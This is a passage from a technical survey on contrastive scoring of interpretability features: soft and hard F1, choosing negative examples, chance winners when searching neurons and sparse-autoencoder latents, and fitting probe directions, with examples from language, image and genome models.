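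For a response at distance $d$ from the threshold, the gate differs from the hard step by $1/(1+e^{d/\tau})$. If no response is closer than $d$, the soft sensitivity and false-positive rate each differ from their hard versions by at most this amount. At $d = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$ the difference is 0.12. Both of Feature A's rates are off by this much, so A scores 0.76 instead of 1. To keep the error in each rate below 1%, every response has to be at least $4.6\tau$ from the threshold, unless errors on opposite sides of it cancel.

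Marchetti and colleagues state that training on soft counts maximises the expected hard score over random cutoffs, exactly if the score is linear in the counts and approximately otherwise. For Feature A, the smooth F1 is 0.88 and the hard F1 averaged over the same random cutoffs is 0.84, which is a small discrepancy.

Tsoi and colleagues prove that smooth F1 and hard F1 converge to the same value as the number of examples grows. But they assume that the average gate value in each group equals the share of that group above the threshold, which is most of what the proof needs to show. The assumption fails for Feature A, where all the positives are above the threshold but their average gate value is 0.88. Lowering the temperature would close that gap, but adding more examples of the same kind would not. The assumption is more plausible if responses spread evenly around the threshold, because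 the errors on either side then cancel. Even then, the smooth score is biased for any finite number of examples.

Soft precision tends to be too low, and more so as the classifier gets more accurate. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports this error in a model of job candidates who decide whether to apply based on how reliable a screening classifier is. The same happens with Feature A, whose hard precision is 4/4. Its soft count of true positives is only 3.52, but its soft count of all firings is still 4 because the small gate values on the negatives make up the difference, so its soft precision is 0.88. Horowitz and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to the denominator. The term depends on hard predictions, which have no useful gradient, so they treat those predictions as constants and update them after each step.

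Although smooth F1 only approximates hard F1, Tsoi and colleagues found that training with it led to a higher hard F1 than training with the logistic loss, with 0.75 against 0.70 on the party conversations and 0.63 against 0.26 on a dataset about salaries. Each figure is an average over cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, which probably favours smooth F1 because it pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, where the cutoff makes little difference. The logistic loss might do much better at a single well-chosen cutoff.

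Bénédict and colleagues got more mixed results with four collections of images and texts. Smooth F1 and the logistic loss always had the best F1 scores of the five losses they compared, and smooth F1 was usually ahead. But the logistic loss had far better precision than all the others on one standard image collection.

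## Choosing the positive and negative examples

A high contrastive score, hard or smooth, shows only that the feature separates the chosen positives from the chosen negatives. It gives no information about inputs unlike either set.

### A cat feature and three sets of negatives

Suppose the strongest inputs of a feature are all photographs of cats. The positives are 100 cat photographs, 90 of which also show a cardboard box. The feature might respond to cats, to furry pets in general, or to cardboard boxes. The table gives the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate for an ideal detector of each, assuming that 2% of the random images show a furry pet other than a cat, and that 1% of the random images and 1% of the dog photographs show a cardboard box.

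| | Random images | Dogs | Empty cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pet detector | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Carton detector | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.10 |

With random images as negative examples, the cat, pet and carton detectors all look like good cat features. Using dog images instead rules out only the pet detector, and using carton images rules out only the carton detector.

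Pooling the negatives would hide most of this. With 1,000 random images, 100 dogs and 100 cartons in a single set, the pet detector scores 0.90 and the carton detector 0.81. It is better to report a separate score for each set of negatives, or the lowest of those scores.

A detector that fires only on cats in cartons would score 0.90 against all three sets. The problem is in the positives, and only more photographs of cats outside cartons would make it obvious.

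### What each kind of negative can rule out

Random inputs show how often a feature fires on ordinary inputs without the concept, provided they are drawn from the dataset of interest. They quickly reveal features that fire on many kinds of input. They are much worse at revealing that a feature fires on one particular kind of input without the concept, because the sample may not include that kind. If it makes up one in a thousand inputs, a random sample of 500 will include none of it about 61% of the time.

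Using other named concepts as negative examples shows which of them a feature also responds to. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark about concepts and their properties, usefully classifies negative concepts by their relation to the positive one. For cats, the negatives might be dogs, which belong to the same broad category; otters, which share some properties, such as fur and whiskers; cartons, which often occur in similar contexts; and volcanoes, chosen at random. However, the feature may also respond to something that isn't on the list, and these examples wouldn't reveal that.

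Near misses are negative examples that share the context or vocabulary of the positives but lack the concept. For a chess feature, they could be reports on draughts tournaments or articles about a stalemate in wage talks. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied autoencoder latents for the language model Llama 3.1 and found it difficult to tell thematically similar latents apart. Judging by the title, a shared string of letters can also cause confusion.

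Texts that activate a similar feature can serve as near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a latent's description on texts where that latent is inactive but another with a similar dictionary direction is active, and reports these results separately from those on random texts where the latent is inactive. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a test in which a language model reads a latent's description and picks which of two texts activates that latent. One text activates only this latent, and the other activates only a similar one. If the description fits both latents equally well, the model picks the right text about half the time.

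In the public collection of 722 expert-labeled latents that motivated McCann's proposed test, 101 latents have the label "plural nouns". A standard test can score all 101 labels highly, because each may well be true. McCann did not run the proposed test. The 101 latents come from two models and 18 layers, so some may detect the same thing in different places.

These tests select negatives by the feature's own response, which is fine for checking a description but not for computing a contrastive score. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the negatives, its false-positive rate is zero by construction. Similar features can help identify candidates, but negatives must be defined by the absence of the concept.

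Minimal pairs differ only in the concept, so shared context cannot explain a difference in response. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses pairs from BLiMP, a collection covering 13 linguistic phenomena, in which one sentence obeys a grammatical rule and the other breaks it. (CE-Bench's story pairs are a looser version of the same idea, and *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) keeps the context fixed and varies only the target.)

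It is hard to construct minimal pairs that differ only in the concept being tested. "The cats sleeps" and "The cats sleep" differ in both grammar and last word, so a feature for the word "sleeps" would separate them. Adding the reverse case, "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep", rules that out. Minimal pairs also test only a narrow range of inputs. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could get a perfect score on pairs of photographs with and without a cat, so minimal pairs can't replace random inputs.

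### Contrastive examples for labelling neurons

The carton example comes from *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, which uses near misses to label neurons in image models. The method starts with the 30 images that activate a neuron most strongly. It pairs each with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. If a carton neuron's top images show cats in cartons, their partners will tend to show cats without cartons.

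If $p$ and $n$ are the CLIP vectors of an image and its partner, both of length 1, the method computes

$$p - \gamma\,(p \cdot n)\,n.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the component of $p$ along $n$, which should include most of what represents the cat. The method averages the results over the 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and picks the label whose CLIP vector best matches the average.

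The near misses also help to generate candidate labels. The researchers showed a vision-language model nine top images for each of 200 latents, with or without their nine partners, and asked for three labels per latent. With the partners, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 without them. The labels generated with the partners also matched the latents' activations significantly better for all but one of the models they tried.

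The final labels were tested by generating images from each one and measuring the neuron's average activation on them as a share of its maximum. Compared with no subtraction, full subtraction raised this share from 28% to 34% for 200 units of ResNet-50 and from 50% to 57% for 200 latents of a sparse autoencoder. The AUC for separating generated images from 500 random photographs rose from 0.81 to 0.87, averaged over four models. A rival method that fits labels to the neuron's whole range of activations also reached 0.87, and its labels correlated better with activations on real images.

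This AUC penalises the label "cat" for a carton neuron, since most generated cats won't be in cartons. But because the negatives are random, it would hardly penalise "cat" for a neuron that responds to all pets.

Near misses can also be too similar to the positives. One latent responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and the method chose the label "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

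Full subtraction did worse than no subtraction on photographs of skin lesions, with a correlation of 0.12 against 0.18. The two sets of photographs had an average similarity of 0.96, and at that similarity full subtraction removes about 92% of a vector's squared length. Half subtraction, with candidate labels that also came from contrasting images, gave the best correlation of all the methods, 0.25. The right amount of contrast therefore depends on the data, and the paper gives no principled way to choose it.

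### Patterns that hold on only one dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a BERT neuron that seemed to be about songs on Quora but dates on Wikipedia. They call this kind of result an interpretability illusion. Across four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, separate enough that a linear classifier can tell which collection a sentence comes from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, but in a different way in each collection.

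A contrastive score can overstate how specific a neuron is to a concept when all the examples come from one dataset. If the positives and negatives all come from Quora, for example, a neuron may score high for questions about songs even though it also responds to Wikipedia sentences that start with a date, because the negatives include no such sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some patterns hold across their four collections of sentences. They divided each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often common tokens occurred in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the token's frequency rose steadily with activation in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for about one pair in 100 million.

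*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict a particular next token are less prone to the illusion. It checks these neurons on text from several sources but concedes that the illusion could still occur. The choice of text collection also affects which features researchers can score. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), 5% of a large autoencoder's latents never fired on one collection, but only 1% never fired on another that was closer to the autoencoder's training data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices such as the text collection account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores.

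Setting aside a random part of the data for testing helps with only some of these problems. It shows whether a result is due to chance or an overly flexible search. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79% of randomly chosen autoencoder latents received a rule describing when they fire, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. A test set drawn at random from Quora still has Quora's quirks, though, so a feature that responds to those quirks instead of the concept can still pass. A stronger test is to choose the feature and its threshold on one collection, fix both, and compute the score on another.

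### Shortcuts and balanced test sets

Positives often share an unintended property. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an example on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder latents. In one of the site's tests, a language model reads a latent's description and a short text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The positives are 17-token passages cut around the latent's strongest activation, so that activation is on the middle token in 91% of them.

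A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives) of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models. The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under an assumption less favourable to the rule, its balanced accuracy is 0.88. Chen found no sign that the language models use this shortcut, but only 16 examples per model could have revealed it.

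Chen recommends reporting any score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. The equivalent for a contrastive score is to also compute it for trivial features such as text length, token position or document source. If the positives are tweets and the negatives are encyclopedia articles, text length alone may score close to 1.

Generated positives can share quirks too. Tian and colleagues found eight latents that scored above 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability but did not fire on any of the texts generated to resemble their real examples. For three of the eight, they suspect the latent did not fire because the generated texts open immediately with the words meant to trigger it.

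Balancing a test set by whether the feature fires hides the feature's misses, just as balancing by label hid the base rate in the earlier rare-concept example. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four texts on which a feature fires and four on which it doesn't. A language model judges whether each text fits the feature's description, and the score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on the two groups. Suppose a concept occurs in one text out of a thousand, and a feature fires on a tenth of the texts that contain it and on nothing else. Only 0.09% of the texts on which the feature doesn't fire contain the concept, so the feature will almost always get a perfect score despite missing 90% of the texts that do.

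### Several scores for one description

A low contrastive score can also mean that the description of the concept is wrong, not that the feature is unspecific. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate such cases by scoring each description in four ways. Three concern the feature's activations:

- Clarity compares texts that a language model writes from the description with random natural texts. It is the absolute value of twice the AUC minus one.
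- Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. A language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the test drops the middle group.
- Purity is the average precision on the same rated texts.

The fourth, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Its purity and responsiveness are high, but its clarity is low because generated texts about belts don't activate it. Another latent's description captures its main concept, but the latent also responds to other things, so its purity is low. On average, latents from Gemma Scope had higher purity than neurons from the same model (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues attribute the lower clarity to the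 difficulty of describing latents precisely enough.

Clarity and responsiveness use an absolute value, so a feature that fires on everything except the concept can get the highest score on both. Purity is therefore closest to specificity in the sense used here, but it depends on how Puri and colleagues choose their texts. They select natural texts by activation level, so the share of positives differs from that in natural text. They also drop texts where the concept is partly present, which removes many near misses. In a comparison of raters, GPT-4o rated the concept as partly present in about 25,000 texts and clearly present in only 20,000.

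The ratings are uncertain. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater in these experiments, agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear positives and on 93% of those it rated as having no trace of the concept. The second group contained 243,000 texts, so the two models disagreed on about 16,000 of them. If GPT-4o mini rated a fifth of those 16,000 as clear positives, at least one in six of its clear positives would be wrong.

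When $\lambda = 1$, random label errors don't change how the soft score ranks features, but a language model's errors are unlikely to be random. Puri and colleagues give the example of a rater that treats a feature for a concept in English as a feature for the concept itself, but describes the equivalent feature in another language as specific to that language. Human labels for a sample of examples, including some near misses, would at least show how large such errors are.

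### Fresh images as positives

When a description is based on the images that activate a feature most strongly, testing it on those same images proves little. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu et al., 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that tests descriptions on newly generated images. SIEVE skips neurons whose strongest activations are not much higher than their median, sorts the top 20 images for each remaining neuron into clusters, and proposes two concepts per cluster. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so the second concept was probably wrong.

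On ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead comes from how SIEVE calculates its average, which excludes every concept that scored below the initial mean. Without the verification step, SIEVE's average is 73%, still well above CLIP-Dissect's, though skipping the less selective neurons may also have raised it.

SIEVE generates no negatives, so the activation rate measures sensitivity. The cutoff limits firing on the original images to 1%, which amounts to a comparison with random images. But if a concept occurs in one image out of a thousand, a neuron that fires on 1% of images has a precision of at most 10%. A neuron for dogs in general could also pass the test for "curly dense coat" if the generator mostly draws dogs. Generating near misses as well, such as sheep or woollen coats, would be a natural extension.

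Generated images also have to resemble the network's training images. SIEVE's rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the visible difference between real aerial images and generated ones.

### Can a finite set of negatives establish specificity?

No finite set of negative examples can prove that a feature responds to only one concept. There are endlessly many inputs without cats, for example, so a feature that is inactive on every negative in a test for cats may still respond to something the test left out.

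A stated set of negatives supports a limited claim about a feature's specificity. If a feature fires on none of 500 random negatives, its false-positive rate on the collection they were drawn from is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. For a concept that occurs in one input in a thousand, this guarantees a precision of only 14%, even if the feature fires on every positive. To guarantee 90%, it would have to fire on none of about 27,000 random negatives. A similar calculation works for chosen kinds of negatives. If a feature fires on none of 100 randomly drawn photographs of empty cartons, it fires on fewer than about 3% of such photographs, so it is not a carton detector.

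Negatives chosen by hand can still miss confusions that nobody thought of. A partial remedy is to use the feature itself to find negatives. Researchers can run it over a large new collection of inputs, sort them by response and remove those that contain the concept. The highest-ranked inputs that remain are the feature's worst false positives in that collection, which might include cartons even if nobody suspected them. Because these inputs are selected for extreme responses, they show what the feature confuses with the concept but not how often it does so. Estimating that frequency still requires a random sample.

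## Searching existing neurons and autoencoder latents

The simplest use of a contrastive score is to find the best feature among those a network already has. Researchers run positive and negative examples through the network, record every unit's response to each example, and score each unit. They then check the best-scoring units on new examples.

This search doesn't need a gradient to change the features, because the candidates are fixed. One can compute every score and sort the list, so the score can use hard cutoffs and rankings, which are useless for gradient descent.

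A unit has a separate activation for each token in a text, so the search also needs a rule for reducing these to one number. Taking the maximum finds units that fire anywhere in the text, but the maximum tends to be higher for longer texts. Taking the average favours units that stay active throughout. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that averages over whole French texts cannot distinguish a unit for French from a unit for French nouns.

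### Expert units

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) searched ten language models for what they call expert units, which are neurons that can classify a concept on their own. For each of 1,641 concepts, they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences with the concept and 100 to 1,000 without it. They took each unit's maximum response to each sentence and scored the unit by average precision. The largest version of GPT-2 they used has 414,720 candidate units, so scoring every unit for every concept produces about 680 million scores. Running the network takes most of the computing time, and they estimate that a base-size BERT needs about six hours on one graphics processor to process all the sentences.

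The concepts are word meanings of two kinds. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, such as "note" meaning a reminder, the negatives don't contain the word. For 297 "homograph" concepts, the negatives contain the same word with another meaning, such as a musical note. A unit that only detects the word "note" gets a perfect score on the sense version but does no better than chance on the homograph version.

The homograph concepts were much harder. In RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, almost every sense concept had a unit with an average precision above 0.9, while the best scores for homographs varied widely. With stricter thresholds (0.997 for senses and 0.985 for homographs), the large GPT-2 had an expert for 15% of the senses and 3% of the homographs. Many of the sense experts may therefore detect a word or a topic rather than a meaning.

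Suau and colleagues also compared the top 1% of units for different concepts. In RoBERTa-large, the sets for "chair" (the seat) and "table" had an intersection over union of 0.458, so about 63% of the top units for chairs were also top units for tables, compared with 1% for random sets. Suau and colleagues treat such overlaps as evidence that the model learns related concepts together. Units that respond to furniture in general would also produce such an overlap, and they would score well for "chair" because few of the negatives are likely to be about furniture. However, the top 1% contains about 2,200 units, and the best few may be more specific.

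*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses the same method to look for personality traits in Llama 3 and other language models. The examples are the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, 12 for each of five traits. A unit's score for a trait measures how well it ranks that trait's 12 statements above the other 48. Harada and Hamada select the 1,000 highest-scoring units per trait for one analysis and the top 10% for another. These quotas would select the same number of units even if the labels were random, so the number selected is not evidence that the units represent a trait.

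Harada and Hamada found that the top units for different traits overlap far less than random selections would. Some of this follows from the design, because every positive for one trait is a negative for the other four, so a unit that ranks the statements about extraversion highest has to rank the others lower. The prompt also asks the model to name the trait, and they measure each unit at the last token, just before the model answers. A high-scoring unit may therefore respond to the answer the model is about to give, and might not respond to descriptions of the trait in ordinary text.

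### Searching by difference in average activation

Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, search for autoencoder latents with which to steer a language model towards medical, financial or legal text. Their method, ContrastiveSteer, averages each latent's activation over up to 200 passages from the domain and over 200 passages from Wikipedia. If $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are these averages for latent $i$, its score is

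$$s_i = \frac{\max(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-},\, 0)}{\max_j \max(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-},\, 0)}.$$

Three latents with differences of 4, 1 and −2 would score 1, 0.25 and 0. The score ranks latents within one search but doesn't show how good the best one is, because the best latent scores 1 even if its difference is tiny. ContrastiveSteer depends less on the top latent than other searches do, because it strengthens all latents in proportion to their scores.

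Joshi and colleagues exclude latents that fire on fewer than 20 of the Wikipedia passages, because averages for rarely active latents are unreliable. This reduces noise, but it also removes the most specific candidates, such as a latent that fires almost only on medical text and therefore on very few Wikipedia passages. Every remaining latent fires on at least 10% of the general passages. That may be acceptable for steering towards a broad topic, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding a latent that responds only to the concept.

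*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and applies a similar search to it. Reading a latent's strongest inputs helps little here, since even an expert can rarely tell what a stretch of DNA does by looking at it. The researchers instead started from existing genome annotations and searched the 32,768 latents of a sparse autoencoder for matches. They call this contrastive feature search, but the score they use varies by concept.

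For prophages, which are virus genomes embedded in bacterial DNA, they used sequences from 100 random genomes. They chose the latent with the largest difference in average activation between the prophages and the bacterial DNA around them. For parts of genes, they used a weighted sum over the bases of a DNA segment,

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3),$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the part in question and 0 outside it. An activation therefore counts once in the latent's favour if it is inside and three times against it if it is outside. In the general contrastive objective, this corresponds to setting $\lambda$ to three times the number of negatives per positive. The researchers listed the top 20 latents for each of 50 segments of a human chromosome and inspected the ones that appeared most often.

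They also used near misses to find a latent for damaging mutations. The damaging mutations shifted a gene's reading frame or ended its protein too early, while the near misses changed a single base with milder effects or none. The researchers listed the 20 latents that responded most to each type of mutation. They kept the latents that were on the lists for both damaging types and removed any that were also on a list for a milder type. Three latents remained, and they chose one for further study.

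The researchers then measured precision, recall and F1, counting any activation above zero as firing. For the mutation latent, they used 500 sequences held out from the search and accepted a firing anywhere in the 100 bases after the mutation. Their test of a latent for the start of an exon (a part of a gene that remains in the final messenger RNA) is less convincing. They counted only the first 25 bases of each exon as positives because of where the latent tended to fire, although the search had used the first 50. Fitting the labels to the latent probably raises its F1. It would be fairer to fix the 25-base rule first and then apply it to new genes.

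The prophage latent shows why having the highest score doesn't establish what a latent responds to. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of DNA, often from viruses, that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. The latent still fired on the spacers when the researchers scrambled them, but it stopped when they replaced the repeats with different scrambled sequences. So at these sites the latent seems to respond to the surroundings in which virus DNA usually occurs, not to the virus DNA itself.

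*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the same latent on its own collection of genomes. The latent fired cleanly on the prophages in some of them, but in others it was noisy or fired on unrelated regions. After some processing to group its firings together, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.636 with the correct answers, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2. That is a respectable result for a single latent, but the uneven firing suggests that the original comparison made it look more reliable than it is. (*G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* uses contrastive feature search on a protein model, with 10,240 latents and annotated RNA-binding regions as the positives.)

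### Chance winners

With thousands of candidates, some units will separate a small set of examples by luck. Suppose a latent's responses are unrelated to the concept and no two of them are equal. With five positives and five negatives, there are

$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

equally likely choices for which five examples get the strongest responses. The chance that these are exactly the five positives is 1/252. Among 32,768 such latents, about 130 would therefore get a perfect AUC and a perfect average precision without having anything to do with the concept.

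The table gives the expected number of these chance winners for the Evo 2 autoencoder and for the units of the large GPT-2.

| Positives and negatives | Chance of a perfect ranking | Expected among 32,768 | Expected among 414,720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 1 in 252 | 130 | 1,646 |
| 7 of each | 1 in 3,432 | 10 | 121 |
| 10 of each | 1 in 184,756 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 of each | 1 in 2,704,156 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

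Each additional pair of examples divides the expected number by almost four, so even very large networks need only a few more examples. If positives are scarce, adding negatives also lowers the expected number. With five positives and 50 negatives, the expected number among 32,768 latents is about 0.01.

These figures are for perfect rankings. Many more unrelated latents would pass a lower threshold by chance. With ten positives and ten negatives, 139 of the 184,756 possible arrangements have an AUC of at least 0.9, so about 25 unrelated latents would reach that score.

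Real autoencoder latents have tied activations, because most latents are zero on most inputs. A latent that fires at random on 1% of inputs can rank all five positives above all the negatives only if it fires on all five, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. Latents that fire often therefore produce most of the perfect rankings that occur by luck.

The mean gap has the opposite problem, because one strong activation on a single positive can be enough for a high score. A latent that fires at random on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of firing on at least one of five positives. If all 32,768 latents fired this way, about 1,600 would fire on at least one positive, and those with the strongest activations could easily rank highest.

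Correlation between the latents' responses doesn't change the expected numbers of chance winners, but it makes the actual numbers vary more from search to search. If many latents respond alike, they tend to win or lose together, so most searches have few chance winners and an occasional search has a great many.

### Confirming the winners

The best protection is to score the winners again on examples not used in the search. If the 130 chance winners are tested on another five positives and five negatives, the expected number that still separate them is about 0.5. With ten of each, it is less than 0.001. The second score is also the one to report, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is usually too high. The search tends to select units whose scores were raised by chance errors.

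A correction for multiple tests serves the same purpose without new data. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of candidates, which gives about 0.0000015 for 32,768 latents. With five positive and five negative examples, even a perfect latent cannot pass, because its p-value (the chance that an unrelated latent would do as well) is 1/252. It would need at least 11 of each. Using the first set of examples to select 20 latents, then testing only those on new examples, raises the level to 0.0025, and a perfect latent can then pass with six of each.

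Another option is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, preferably many times. The best scores from the shuffled searches show how high scores can get by chance with these latents, including the effects of ties and correlations.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, searched in the other direction, from neurons to concepts, and tested the results on new images. They trained an image classifier on ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and studied the 64 neurons in one of its layers. For each neuron, a program compared the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum with those that activated it to at most 20%, then searched for a concept or combination of concepts that separated the two groups.

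Sen Sarma and colleagues retrieved up to 100 images per label from Google and set aside a fifth of them. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of the other images activated the neuron, which was true for 32 of the 64 neurons. On the images set aside, they applied the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the responses to one group tend to rank above those to another, or equivalently whether the AUC differs from ½. Of the 32 neurons with confirmed labels, 29 passed at the 0.05 level.

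If all 32 labels were wrong, fewer than two would pass on average, so luck cannot explain the overall result. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, 26 neurons still pass. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to limit false discoveries to 5% of the accepted results. It sorts the p-values and accepts the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/32$. All 29 neurons pass this test.

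But a significant difference doesn't make a neuron specific. The neuron labelled "fence" fired on all the fence images in the second part, but also on 79% of the images for other labels. Its p-value is 0.0006, but its AUC works out at only about 0.72. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" is much more selective, firing on 95% of the crosswalk images and 23% of the images for other labels. Both count as confirmed, so readers have to check the false-positive rates to see how specific they are.

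New examples also don't help if they have the same gaps as the old ones. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its firings were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random non-title tokens that they barely affected the score.

### Concepts spread over several units

Six of the 32 confirmed neurons in the study by Sen Sarma and colleagues have the same label, "snowy mountain". Networks often use several units for one concept, so the best single unit can be misleading.

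Suppose the concept is "athlete", and a network has one latent each for footballers, swimmers and runners. If these are the only athletes in the data and are equally common, each latent has a sensitivity of one third and no false positives. Another latent, for famous people, fires on all the athletes and 10% of the negatives. If latents are scored by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, the search returns the latent for famous people, which scores 0.90, while the other three score 0.33. But a rule that predicts "athlete" whenever any of those three fires would identify athletes perfectly.

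Gurnee and colleagues address this with $k$-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most $k$ neurons. They trained these probes for over 100 concepts on seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. There are far too many subsets of neurons to try them all, so they first kept only the neurons with the largest mean gaps. They then repeatedly trained a classifier on the remaining neurons and removed those with the smallest weights, going from 256 neurons down to one. For small $k$, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of the neurons kept in the first step. However, the first step may discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

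One set of probes tested for compound words such as "social security", using text that contained only one of the two words as negatives. Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", the total was higher for that phrase than for nearly everything else. The three neurons have different false positives, so they seldom all fire together on other text. If each fired independently on 5% of ordinary text, all three would fire together on about 0.01% of it.

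Combining latents raises sensitivity in the athlete example and precision in the "social security" example. A good probe with several neurons doesn't by itself show which of the two is happening, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking whether the neurons fire together. If only one fires on each positive example, the concept is probably a union of narrower ones. If all of them fire on every positive example, the network may be representing the concept in superposition, or it may be combining separate properties. For instance, "living female footballer" could be the overlap of a neuron for living people, one for women and one for football.

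Searching for combinations also increases the number of candidates. There are about 5.9 trillion ways to choose three of 32,768 latents. If one scores each trio by the sum of its activations, the Bonferroni correction requires at least 25 positives and 25 negatives, compared with 11 of each for single latents. Fitting a separate weight for each latent makes it even easier to separate the examples by chance, so testing on new examples is even more important.

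Sparse autoencoders should make such combinations less necessary, since researchers train them in the hope that each concept will get its own latent. Researchers can test this by comparing the best latents with an ordinary probe trained on all of the network's original activations. In the Gemma Scope experiments on first letters, no autoencoder's latents matched the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes such comparisons on many datasets and finds that the results depend heavily on the task. Results range only from 0.99 to 1 on one dataset, but from 0.55 to 0.86 on another. An easy concept is therefore a poor test of whether latents are better or worse than a probe, because almost any method can detect it.

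## Learning a new direction for a concept

A search can only return existing neurons or latents. If none matches a concept well, researchers can use the labelled examples to learn a new direction. There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers cannot score and rank them all. Gradient descent can find a good one if the score is differentiable.

Optimisation also makes overfitting much easier. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a direction and a threshold can perfectly separate almost any $d+1$ examples, whatever their labels. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so a perfect score is possible on 2,305 examples with random labels, and on 4,610 examples for half of all labellings. By contrast, in a search over 32,768 latents, ten positives and ten negatives are enough to make it unlikely that any latent separates them perfectly by chance. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude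 Representations* (2026) reports an extreme example of overfitting, in which a probe with 4,096 weights was fitted to only 26 numerical magnitudes. The fit was perfect at every layer, so it was no help in choosing a layer.

### Fitting a direction and a threshold

The aim is to find the direction $v$ and threshold $\theta$ with the highest soft score, keeping the length of $v$ at 1 to rule out the scale shortcut. One way to do this is:

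1. Record one activation vector per example at a chosen layer, and divide the examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives and scale the result to length 1. This is the starting direction. Set $\theta$ halfway between the two groups' average responses and $\tau$ to roughly the spread of the responses.
3. Compute the gradient on the training examples, move $v$ and $\theta$ a small step along it, and divide $v$ by its new length.
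4. Repeat step 3 while lowering $\tau$, and keep the version that scores best on the validation set.
5. Fix $v$ and $\theta$ and compute the hard score on the test set, which should include near misses.

The starting direction matters because the soft score has almost no gradient for positives far below the threshold. The starting direction here is the difference of means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of positives and negatives. It is also commonly used as the concept direction without further training. Scaled to length 1, it gives the largest gap between the mean projections of positives and negatives of any unit direction. When the examples are minimal pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

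The other standard choice is the weight vector of a logistic probe, a linear probe trained with the logistic loss. Both choices are simpler to compute than the soft-score direction, but the three directions generally differ.

### Why the three directions differ

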